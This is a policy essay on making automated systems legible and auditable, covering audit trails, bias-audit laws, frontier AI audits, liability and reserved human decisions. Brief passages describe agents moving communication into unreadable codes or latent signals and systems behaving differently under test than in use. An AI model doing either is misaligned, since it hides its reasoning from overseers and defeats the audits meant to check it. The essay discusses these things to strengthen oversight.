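Regulators had no single record of who had placed which orders in the market. After the crash, the SEC set out to create one, the Consolidated Audit Trail, for shares and share options. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), it adopted the rule requiring the trail in July 2012 and approved the plan for building it in November 2016, six and a half years after the crash. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* reports a decade of delays and more than $500 million spent building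 the system.

Every firm that handles an order reports to the trail what it did and gives the order an identifier, and the central system uses the identifiers to link the reports into a single history. Regulators receive the corrected history on the fifth day after the trade. When the SEC approved the plan, it expected the central database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original budget for 2025 was about $249 million, nearly four and a half times as much, largely because trading had grown.

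Recording kept up with that growth fairly well. The number of recorded events rose from 109 trillion in 2022 to 154 trillion in 2024, or about 600 billion per trading day. Cloud computing cost $136 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2024, so the cost per event fell by around 30%. Recording gets cheaper because computers do it, but no comparable trend makes it easier for a person to understand 600 billion events.

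If share prices crashed again, the trail should save investigators much of the work of collecting and matching records. But it doesn't cover futures, so it wouldn't show them a sale like the one regulators described in 2010. Even for shares, it would show who sold and who bought but not why, and investigators would still have to look for the reason in the seller's software and instructions. This kind of auditability still seems well worth having for a market, because it gives regulators a better place to start an explanation.

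The trail's future is unsettled. A federal court invalidated its funding plan in July 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported. The SEC then approved a series of savings that have cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. On 20 November 2026 it proposed taking direct control of the system from the 29 self-regulating bodies that own it, most of them stock exchanges. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, firms would report much the same information as they do now, and the SEC would pay its share of the costs with money from Congress. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the official register, as Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) notes.

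### Agents that do not need words

Trading programs at least send orders in a format that people designed. AI agents usually communicate in ordinary language because their models learned from human text, but this may change. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* mentions a 2025 demonstration in which two agents detected that they were both machines and switched from speech to a sound-based code. Other agents now exchange the stored results of a model's internal calculations instead of text.

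These signals can carry far more information than text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it chooses each token from a list of 100,000, a token can carry at most about 17 bits. If its internal state at that moment consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, sending the state directly gives the receiver up to 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many. Much of this may be useless to the receiver. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, similarly estimates that the difference is a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

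There is some evidence that agents also perform better when they don't have to communicate in readable messages. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), agents trained to exchange internal states directly explored more possibilities and succeeded more often at their tasks. If such results hold up outside the laboratory, a company that insists on readable messages will have slower or less capable agents than its competitors, so it will have a reason to give up readability even if it has nothing to hide.

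*Beyond tokens* describes a compromise in which agents use language for final answers and justifications, where people need to check them, and internal signals for everything in between. This keeps the final output readable but leaves no readable record of the exchanges that led to it. If two agents settled a price through internal signals, their written justification might leave out whatever decided it.

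A regulator could require agents to send a written message alongside each internal signal, but the receiving agent might act on the signal and ignore the message. Checking only whether the agents complete their task doesn't reveal what they communicated. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an audit method that separates the benefit of receiving any signal from the benefit of its content. The method can show whether the content mattered, but it doesn't translate the content into words. A simpler rule would require plain language between agents from different organisations and let each organisation choose how its own agents communicate. Exchanges between organisations would be somewhat less efficient, but people could still read these exchanges, which no single organisation controls.

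Responsibility is weakest when agents from different organisations deal with each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that follow agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. One organisation can inspect and change the whole system only in the first case. In the other two, failures can arise in interactions that no single organisation controls. The report also examines failures in which communication between agents drifts until people can no longer read it.

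### Testing the rules on the city

The three agents in the invented city influence each other through rents, which everyone can see, and not through secret signals. A rule requiring readable messages would therefore change nothing. The city as a whole isn't legible because nobody has to explain what the three agents do together.

The AI Act wouldn't close this gap. If the city were in the EU, the Act would probably treat the benefit agent as high-risk, because it decides on public assistance. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers credit checks on individuals, but many buyers of rental buildings are companies, and the list doesn't mention setting rents. So the Act would require logs and explanations from only one of the three agents, which accounts for a small part of the problem by itself.

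Extending the duties to all three would help less than one might expect. Suppose a tenant asks what would have changed her rent. The landlord's agent charges the going rate for similar flats, so her rent would have been the same if she alone had received less housing benefit. That is true of every tenant, but if all of them had received less, the going rate would have risen less. A hundred thousand correct explanations would suggest that housing benefit has no effect on rents, when it has a large one. The court's standard works well for a customer who wants to know why she was refused a phone contract, but it can't reveal an effect that appears only when many decisions change together.

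The city could link the records, as an audit trail does, by giving each rent an identifier that also appears on the tenant's benefit payment and the building's loan. An analyst could then follow an increase from one organisation to the next. She would still need to work out what caused what, as the mayor's adviser did, but she would no longer depend on the bank's goodwill for the data.

A less demanding requirement would be for each organisation to publish how its agent responds to a standard change. The city could ask all three what their agents would do if rents rose by 1%. The benefit office would report how much more it would pay, and the bank how much more it would lend. An economist would then estimate how much the extra money from each would raise rents. If the estimates were 0.5% and 0.4%, anyone who knew the method could add them up and see that a small initial rise would grow tenfold.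 The organisations would not have to disclose source code or tenants' names.

This would make the city as a whole more legible, which none of the explanations of individual decisions did. But the answers would go out of date whenever someone retrained an agent, so the organisations would have to repeat the exercise after every important change. An organisation could also design its agent to respond mildly in the test and more strongly in the market. With a thousand agents, the published answers would fill a table few people could read, so the city would need either good advisers or rules that kept the systems simpler.

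### Legibility as a tool of power

The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" in a more threatening sense. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) argues that governments simplify a society to count, tax and control it, and that the simplification damages what it leaves out. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, whose value officials could read from a table. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and other life that kept the soil healthy. Villagers also lost firewood, fodder and medicinal plants that had never appeared in the table.

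Legibility rules for AI could cause similar distortions. Suppose a city requires landlords to justify every rent using ten approved factors, such as floor area and distance from the centre. One landlord has kept an elderly tenant's rent low for years because she looks after the stairwell and lets in the plumber. None of the approved factors covers this, so his software raises her rent to the standard figure. The rule lets the city explain her rent but ends an arrangement that worked.

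Lumbroso answers that a record can also preserve what the decision-maker knew, in their own words, so that a colleague can judge it. He contrasts this with felony sentencing in Virginia, where the state counted how often judges complied with its guidelines but didn't require them to record their reasons for the discretionary choices at issue. An econometric study later found racial patterns in how judges treated defendants with identical risk scores, but nobody could examine the judges' reasons in individual cases. In the city, a free-text reason would have saved the stairwell arrangement, although thousands of such reasons would be harder to compare than ten boxes.

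Scott's other worry, about power, is harder to answer. Linked records of rents, loans and benefits would show the city why rents were rising, but they would also show which tenants were in arrears and which buildings housed the people who complained most. A council could use that information to break a rent strike. The audit trail raised a similar concern, because it originally contained the name, address and date of birth of investors across the US market. In January 2026 the SEC approved an end to collecting these details and ordered the deletion of those already in the system. It expected the change to save $7 million to $9 million a year. Its new proposal would limit use of the data to authorised regulatory staff, but would also bring the whole database under the SEC's direct control.

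*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) uses "scrutability" for roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility, in which the public can understand its regulators rather than the other way round. If a city publishes its benefit formula and makes the bank publish how its lending responds to rents, residents learn about powerful organisations without those organisations learning any more about residents. This suggests making the workings of systems public and keeping records about people private by default, with exceptions only where an investigator needs them.

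Openness towards citizens doesn't entirely remove the problem of power, because some people are better able to use the information than others. If a city publishes its benefit formula, for example, landlords may have the best software for working out how far they can raise rents before the formula stops covering the increase. The city would still be better off publishing the formula, because secrecy would mostly keep it from tenants, while landlords can learn a great deal about it by watching what the benefit office pays.

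### Could AI make government easier to scrutinise?

Human bureaucracy is often hard to understand, so it would be unfair to compare automated government with an ideal. Caputo describes a dilemma that goes back to 1887, when the US created a commission of experts to regulate the railways. Governments need expertise to deal with complicated technology, but the more expert they become, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to oversee them. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted while deliberating on one technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

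American law came to require agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information. Caputo argues that each requirement made particular decisions easier to review, but together they made government harder to understand. The US recently took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. The agency had to process 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the law asks for a "concise general statement". Adding logging and explanation duties for AI on top of the existing ones could make government even harder to understand.

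Caputo thinks AI could solve this problem by making complicated decisions easier to understand without making them simpler. A resident could ask an AI system which assumptions the new air-quality limit depends on, where the agency defended them, and which comments disputed them. A court could examine the agency's reasoning instead of mainly checking that the agency had followed the right procedure.

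Automated decisions can also be rerun with different facts, which strengthens Caputo's argument, though the argument doesn't depend on it. If a clerk refuses a tenant's claim, nobody can find out what he would have decided had she lived in a richer district. The clerk may not know himself, and he can't forget the first case before judging the second. An inspector with access to the benefit agent can change the address and run the case again in seconds, then do the same for 10,000 cases and look for a pattern. So an automated office could be considerably easier to examine than the human one it replaced, even if nobody understood its internal calculations, provided it had kept the exact version of the agent it used.

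However, if AI makes a 200-page document take a tenth of the effort to read, it may do the same for writing one, and agencies that fear lawsuits have a strong incentive to write more. The resident would also understand the air-quality limit only as well as her AI system explained it, and people are not good at noticing when such explanations are wrong. Caputo says that his proposals would need testing, monitoring and legal safeguards, and no government has yet shown that AI can improve public scrutiny on this scale.

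His legal proposals are meant to make scrutiny possible. Each agency would keep a file on every AI system it used for official action, covering the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An update that effectively changed the rule the system applied would require a new public procedure, just as rewriting the rule would. US agencies would have much to document, since they reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". One file can cover millions of decisions, so this work might grow more slowly than the number of decisions. But each agency would be documenting its own conduct, so courts would need some outside assurance that the files were true.

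## Independent audits and what they can detect

A court can't tell from an agency's own file whether the agency ran the tests it describes, so someone outside the agency has to check. How much an audit adds depends on its criteria, the auditor's access and independence, and what happens when a system fails the audit.

Suppose the invented city orders an audit of its benefit agent. The audit needs a criterion that different auditors can test in the same way, such as whether at most one payment in 100 differs from the formula by more than €5. If the criterion were "the agent must be fair", two auditors could see the same evidence and disagree. The auditor also needs access to all the payments, since an office that picks the sample can leave out the embarrassing ones. If the office hires the auditor and can hire a different one next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. And if an unfavorable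 report has no consequences, the office can ignore it.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that American and European laws call for AI audits but often leave vague what auditing an AI system means.

### What an auditor examines

An auditor can examine a model by itself, such as the language model behind the benefit agent, by marking its answers to test questions. This might show that the model is bad at arithmetic, but not whether the city refuses people who qualify for help. To find that out, the auditor has to examine the deployed system, including the data, thresholds and staff around the model.

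An auditor can also examine the benefit office's controls, such as who tests an update and what staff do with complaints. This is usually cheaper than checking decisions, but an office can follow sensible procedures and still pay people the wrong amount. In a separate audit, an auditor would look at how the benefit, rent and credit agents influence each other, which none of the other audits would reveal.

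New York City requires audits of deployed hiring tools, but only for bias. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms' compliance with the Act. From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large AI developers to have outsiders audit their compliance and internal controls. Those developers must also publish how far outsiders helped to assess their models, but the act sets no minimum for outside involvement. None of these laws requires an audit of the combined effect of different organisations' systems.

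### How many decisions an auditor has to check

An auditor who checks decisions at random can learn a lot from a small sample. If a fraction p of decisions are faulty, the probability that n checks all miss the fault is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, the auditor needs about 300 checks for a fault that affects 1% of decisions, and about 30,000 for one that affects one in 10,000.

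This formula doesn't include the total number of decisions. If the city's decisions doubled every year, the share that the auditor checked would halve, but the same 300 checks would be just as likely to reveal a fault affecting 1% of decisions. Automation also helps the auditor, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. Once she has found one wrong payment and its cause, she can search for all the others like it, which she couldn't do with a tired clerk's slips.

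She has to recognise the fault when she sees it. If she spots it in only half of the faulty decisions she checks, she needs 600 checks instead of 300.

An auditor's chance of finding a fault in a sample of a given size depends on the fault's rate, but people may care more about the number of people harmed. If the city decides a million claims a year, a one-in-10,000 fault harms 100 people. If it decides ten million, a fault that harms 100 people affects only one claim in 100,000, and the auditor needs 300,000 checks rather than 30,000 to have the same chance of finding it. To keep that chance constant for faults that harm 100 people, the auditor has to increase the number of checks in proportion to the number of claims.

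Auditors can find rare errors with far fewer checks if they know where to look. Suppose one claimant in 1,000 is a seasonal worker and the agent gets a tenth of their claims wrong. Only one claim in 10,000 is faulty, so random sampling takes 30,000 checks, but an auditor who looks only at seasonal workers needs about 30. But she must first suspect that the agent mishandles seasonal workers' claims, which takes some understanding of the system or a good source of complaints.

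The formula assumes that the auditor samples from all the decisions. If a software fault led the agent to refuse every claim for three or four days, about 1% of the year's decisions would be wrong, and 300 checks spread over the year would probably include at least one of them. If the auditor took all 300 from a single week without the fault, she would find none of them.

Some faults don't show up in any sample of individual decisions. In the invented city, no single rent or benefit payment was wrong, so the auditor would have learned no more from three million checks than from three hundred. Deliberate concealment can also hide faults from an audit. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers found the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Auditors of AI systems may also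 have to examine real decisions, in case a system can tell test cases from real ones.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

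The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool advances, then divides it by the share for the most successful group. If a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with the law, though other discrimination laws would apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

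For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The roughly 95% of employers without a confirmed audit were not necessarily breaking the law. It applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions.

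An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether an employer has broken the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one company's behaviour.

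The results that employers published looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, but people in the auditing business told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, score below that. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. This may have been sensible, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a bad ratio on a company's website could become evidence in a more expensive discrimination case.

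Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 published audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The audits were also seriously weakened by missing data on candidates' sex and race, which can hide a bad result. Suppose a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.9. It also advances 20 of another 100 candidates who did not state their sex. If all 100 were women, the tool advanced 110 of 300 women, and the ratio is 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools which seemed to meet the rule could often have failed it once they allowed for such gaps.

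Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The department also relied on complaints from the public, but when the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include having employers demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

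New York tried a weak version of algorithm audits, so its experience doesn't show that such audits don't work. Employers largely decided whether they needed an audit, no result led to a penalty, and the department missed most of what a second reader found. The Comptroller's review is itself an argument for auditing, because it uncovered these weaknesses.

Auditors also need to know which systems exist. New York City relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). The city's technology office says its latest annual report documents a record number of algorithmic tools, but the increase may reflect better reporting, greater use or both. Auditors who sample from such reports will miss any tool that an agency forgot to include.

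### Audits as rituals

*The Audit Society* (1997), accounting professor Michael Power's study of the rapid spread of auditing in Britain, describes a more general way for audits to fail. Auditors often can't examine an organisation's work in depth, so they examine its systems for controlling the work. The organisation responds by producing the records that auditors like to see. Power called these audits "rituals of verification" because they reassure people whether or not the work is any good. When auditors miss a scandal, people usually call for more audits.

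AI could make this worse by making paperwork much easier to produce. A company could produce a 300-page account of its controls overnight, and an auditor with a deadline would probably ask an AI system to summarise it. This could happen every year without anyone learning how the company's systems behave.

Defenders of auditing reply that access and incentives matter more than paperwork. Pollution control offers good evidence for this. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and remeasured some of the emissions as a check. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and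 their factories then polluted less.

Changing who picks, pays and checks the auditor can turn a formality into a real audit. This may be harder for AI, because there is no agreed way to measure how well a company manages the risks of a new model. In a pollution audit, a second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney.

### What Illinois will require

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar laws that don't require audits. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates wanted audits in those laws too but failed to keep them in.

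The audits will apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They cover catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The audits do not cover hiring tools or a city's housing market.

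Each developer writes and publishes its own framework for managing these risks. The act lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, but lets the developer decide how strict to be. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the auditor confirms that companies comply with their own standards. A developer that promises ten safety tests and runs nine would have to explain the deviation, while one that promises two and runs both would pass. This comes close to what Power warned about, because the auditor mostly checks the company's controls and doesn't judge whether the model is safe.

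The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. To protect trade secrets and security, the company can make them work on its premises and stop them from copying documents or taking notes. The act doesn't expressly give them the right to run their own tests on the model.

The act forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help companies and regulators avoid dishonest auditors, but companies could still choose the most lenient honest one.

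The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state. It faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Even for the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The act doesn't require a company to follow the auditor's recommendations or withdraw a model after a bad report. A company can be penalized for breaking its promises but not for making modest ones, so it has some reason to promise less.

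Illinois has still avoided one of New York's main mistakes. Its audit requirement depends on a developer's revenue and the computing power used to train a model, which are easier to establish than how heavily a recruiter relies on a score. So if a large developer published no audit report in 2029, outsiders could reasonably suspect a violation. MultiState also notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, which New York's department evidently lacked.

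An annual audit may be too infrequent for AI. If a company changes its model every month, an auditor who visits once a year can study the current version but has to trust the company's records of the other eleven. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company all year, could examine each change before release and hear from employees who have doubts about it. US bank supervisors already station examiners at the largest banks for similar reasons. But someone who spends years among a company's staff may come to see its risks as they do, so evaluators would probably need to rotate and report to somebody outside the company.

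### Letting AI read the files

AI can reduce the number of cases that a human auditor has to read. Suppose an agent makes ten million decisions, of which 1,000 are faulty. An AI checker reads them all and flags 90% of the faulty decisions and 1% of the sound ones. It flags about 101,000 decisions, and 900 of them are faulty, or roughly one in 112. An auditor who samples the flagged decisions needs to read about 340 to have a 95% chance of finding a faulty one, compared with 30,000 without the checker.

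The other 100 faulty decisions are now harder for people to find. They are among the 9.9 million decisions that the checker passed, so an auditor would need about 300,000 random checks to have the same chance of seeing one. If the checker shares blind spots with the agent, as AI systems often do, the faults it missed may include the worst ones. An auditor could still use the checker to find the kinds of faults it recognises, but she shouldn't assume that the decisions it passes are sound. She would do better to use some of the time it saves her to examine complaints and unusual groups of claimants, and to try checkers built in different ways.

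AI can't replace missing evidence. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an auditing company, built software to automate New York's bias audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* describes the problems they had with the reliability of the data and with the measures that the law prescribes. Software can calculate an audit's ratios quickly, but they may still be wrong if candidates haven't stated their race.

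### Liability and insurance

If companies had to pay for the harm their systems do, they would have a reason to want audits that find faults. Suppose the law makes the company that skipped a €30 check liable for all €40 of harm per case, and it buys insurance at 10% above the expected harm. Without the check, it pays a premium of €44 per case. If the check prevents nine tenths of the harm, the premium falls to €4.40 and the company pays €34.40 including the check, so checking saves it almost €10 per case.

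The insurer can't take the company's word that it checks its agent's work, so it has a reason to send an auditor. This is better than letting the company choose the auditor, because the insurer loses money when faults go unnoticed. Catalini and colleagues expect insuring the results of AI work to become one of the most valuable services in an automated economy, because agents can produce the work cheaply but can't guarantee it.

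Insurance works best for harms that are frequent and independent. If 1,000 companies each have an unrelated 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set its premiums accordingly. If all 1,000 use the same model and fail together, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. Insurers may refuse to cover that risk, or charge too little for it because they have never seen it happen. Someone also has to notice the harm and trace it to the company, which may be difficult when the damage is slow or widespread.

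Liability can also discourage audits, as it seems to have done in New York, where a published result could help someone sue. *Null Compliance* notes that no US federal body had offered employers protection from liability for publishing such results. A law could, for example, protect a company that publishes a fault and repairs it within 90 days, but not one that hides a fault. Lawmakers would have to keep this protection narrow, because a company that expected it might put off looking for faults until they had harmed people.

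### Auditing several systems together

Liability doesn't help much if nobody has done anything wrong. In the invented city, a tenant couldn't easily sue the landlord, the bank or the benefit office for the rent increase, and an insurer covering one of them would have no reason to investigate the other two.

The city could order an audit of all three agents that sets a limit on their joint effect, for example that a 1% shock must not raise rents by more than 3% in total. The auditor would take copies of the agents, raise rents by 1% in a simulation, and let the agents respond to each other until rents settled. Within an afternoon, this could reveal a joint effect that no sample of individual decisions would show. It would also be harder to cheat than asking each organisation to report how its own agent responds, provided the auditor could confirm that the copies matched the agents in use.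 The result would still depend on the auditor's assumptions about how tenants and buyers behave.

The auditor would need a legal right to copies from all three organisations, and the council would need the power to order a change if the city failed. A city council might have that power over its own benefit agent but not over a bank. Higher levels of government can limit what a city may require. Illinois's frontier AI safety law reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the exclusion of local AI regulation among the law's distinctive features.

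Even basic data are missing for a whole economy. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) looks for signs that economic activity is passing from people to AI agents and robots. It notes that there are no comparable worldwide data yet on how complete companies' logs are, what model errors cost or how often people override automated systems. Without such data, a national auditor could hardly know which systems to test together. She might start with those that move the most money or affect the most people, and repeat the simulation whenever one changed substantially. She would probably miss some important interactions among smaller systems, so people would still need a way to report effects that no single organisation could explain.

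## Decisions reserved for people

An audit usually finds faults only after a system has been deciding people's cases for some time. Some decisions may matter so much that a society reserves them for people, even if an automated system does well in audits. In the invented city, for example, the council could rule that only an official may end a tenant's housing benefit.

This differs from human review, in which the benefit agent would decide to end the payments but an official would have to approve, change or reject that decision. It also differs from a right of appeal, in which the agent's decision would take effect and the tenant could then ask a person to reconsider it. Appeals cost little because most people never make one, which is also their weakness. If the agent wrongly ended 1,000 tenants' benefits in a year and one in ten appealed, 900 tenants would lose their money even if every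 appeal succeeded. If the council reserved the decision, an official would consider all 1,000 cases without the tenants having to ask, though she would make some mistakes.

In practice, reserving a decision for a person can look a lot like asking them to review a machine's decision. Few rules stop officials from seeing what a machine recommends, so under the same law, officials in one office may decide for themselves while those in another quickly approve the recommendation.

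### Someone has to answer for it

One argument for reserving decisions starts from the premise that anyone with power over others should have to justify how they use it and face consequences for misusing it. An AI system can't be held accountable in this way, because voters can't vote it out and courts can't imprison it. A person can fairly answer only for a decision she made or could have changed, so if someone must answer for a decision, a person has to make it.

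But people already answer for decisions they never saw. A minister answers to parliament for the work of thousands of clerks, and a carmaker pays for a faulty brake that none of its directors inspected. Without reserving any cases for people, the city could still make the head of the benefit office responsible for everything the agent does.

This objection seems right for harms that money can repair. It is less convincing for killing or imprisonment, where criminal liability usually depends on what somebody knew and intended. If an automated weapon kills a family that nobody chose to target, there may be nobody to convict. The argument also doesn't support a rule that holds an official responsible for decisions she has no time to consider, because she would take the blame for results she couldn't change.

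### Choices about values

How much housing benefit raises rents is a question of fact, and an AI system may answer it better than any official. Whether lower rents for most tenants justify a smaller benefit for the poorest depends on what residents care about, and knowing more about housing doesn't give anyone the authority to decide that for them. If the people who have to live with such a choice are entitled to make it, directly or through someone they elect, a council shouldn't leave it to an AI system.

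However, facts and values are often hard to separate, and an AI system might represent residents' values better than the council does. Suppose only one resident in three votes in council elections, while the system interviews all of them every year. Its forecast of their choices could easily match what they want better than the council's decisions do. Defenders of reserved decisions can reply that people often don't know what they want until they have argued about it, and that letting the forecast decide would take away residents' power to vote out the decision-maker.

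Even if this reply succeeds, the argument supports reserving fewer decisions than it first seems to. It gives good reason for the council to choose how much weight poor tenants' interests should get, perhaps every few years, but little reason to reserve the decision on each payment for people once the council has settled the formula.

### Keeping people necessary

A third argument follows from Kulveit and colleagues' claim that institutions serve people partly because institutions depend on people. A law reserving certain decisions for people would preserve some of that dependence, because the people making those decisions could refuse to go along with something they thought was wrong.

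In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often declared that the goods were worth 39. The state needed a jury to convict, so ordinary people could soften a law they had no vote to change.

But a legal requirement to involve people is a weaker protection than a need for their work. A bakers' strike leaves people without bread, whereas if officials refuse to sign something that only the law requires them to sign, the government can appoint more obedient officials or repeal the requirement, and everything runs as before. The protection depends on the same state it is supposed to restrain. It also gives influence to the people who sign, who may have little in common with everybody else.

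This objection applies less to juries, because courts choose new jurors for each trial and a minister can't replace them with his friends. The argument is therefore stronger for decisions spread among many ordinary people than for decisions reserved for a few officials.

### European law and its exceptions

The best-known general rule is Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

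An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result, so a right of appeal in effect replaces the reserved decision.

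A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate a score and another act on it. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, was the EU Court of Justice's first judgment on the article. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. But a lender generally can't explain a score it didn't calculate.

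The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies escape the law by calling the score mere preparation. It also described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains.

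As Verfassungsblog points out, the same credit score may now count as a decision if a bank refuses everyone below a threshold, but not if the bank treats it as one factor among several. Landlords, employers and insurers use such scores too. A credit agency has to tell people beforehand if it is making a decision, but it may not know at that point whether it is.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change could have made it easier for companies to claim that a contract required an automated decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the change in its draft. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Lewis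 Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can't begin until the Parliament also has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

Britain has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they inform those people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A general prohibition, with exceptions, now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnicity. The act treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", so a token approval shouldn't be enough to avoid these duties.

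In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act lets a public authority fully automate a decision only if a law permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. This fits the argument about values, because it leaves the weighing of competing considerations to people. Separate rules for taxes and social benefits are looser and let software decide unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A legislature can also remove the discretion, for example by changing "the office may grant extra help" to "the office must grant €50". Software can then decide, but nobody can make an exception for a tenant whose situation the law didn't foresee.

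### Firing decisions in California

California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that "primarily relies" on one must "direct a human to corroborate the decision", according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* described the Act more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

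The reviewer can corroborate the output with the system's data or other evidence, such as samples of the employee's work or witness interviews. If she can't, or if she finds the output misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied mainly on an automated system and that a person confirmed the result.

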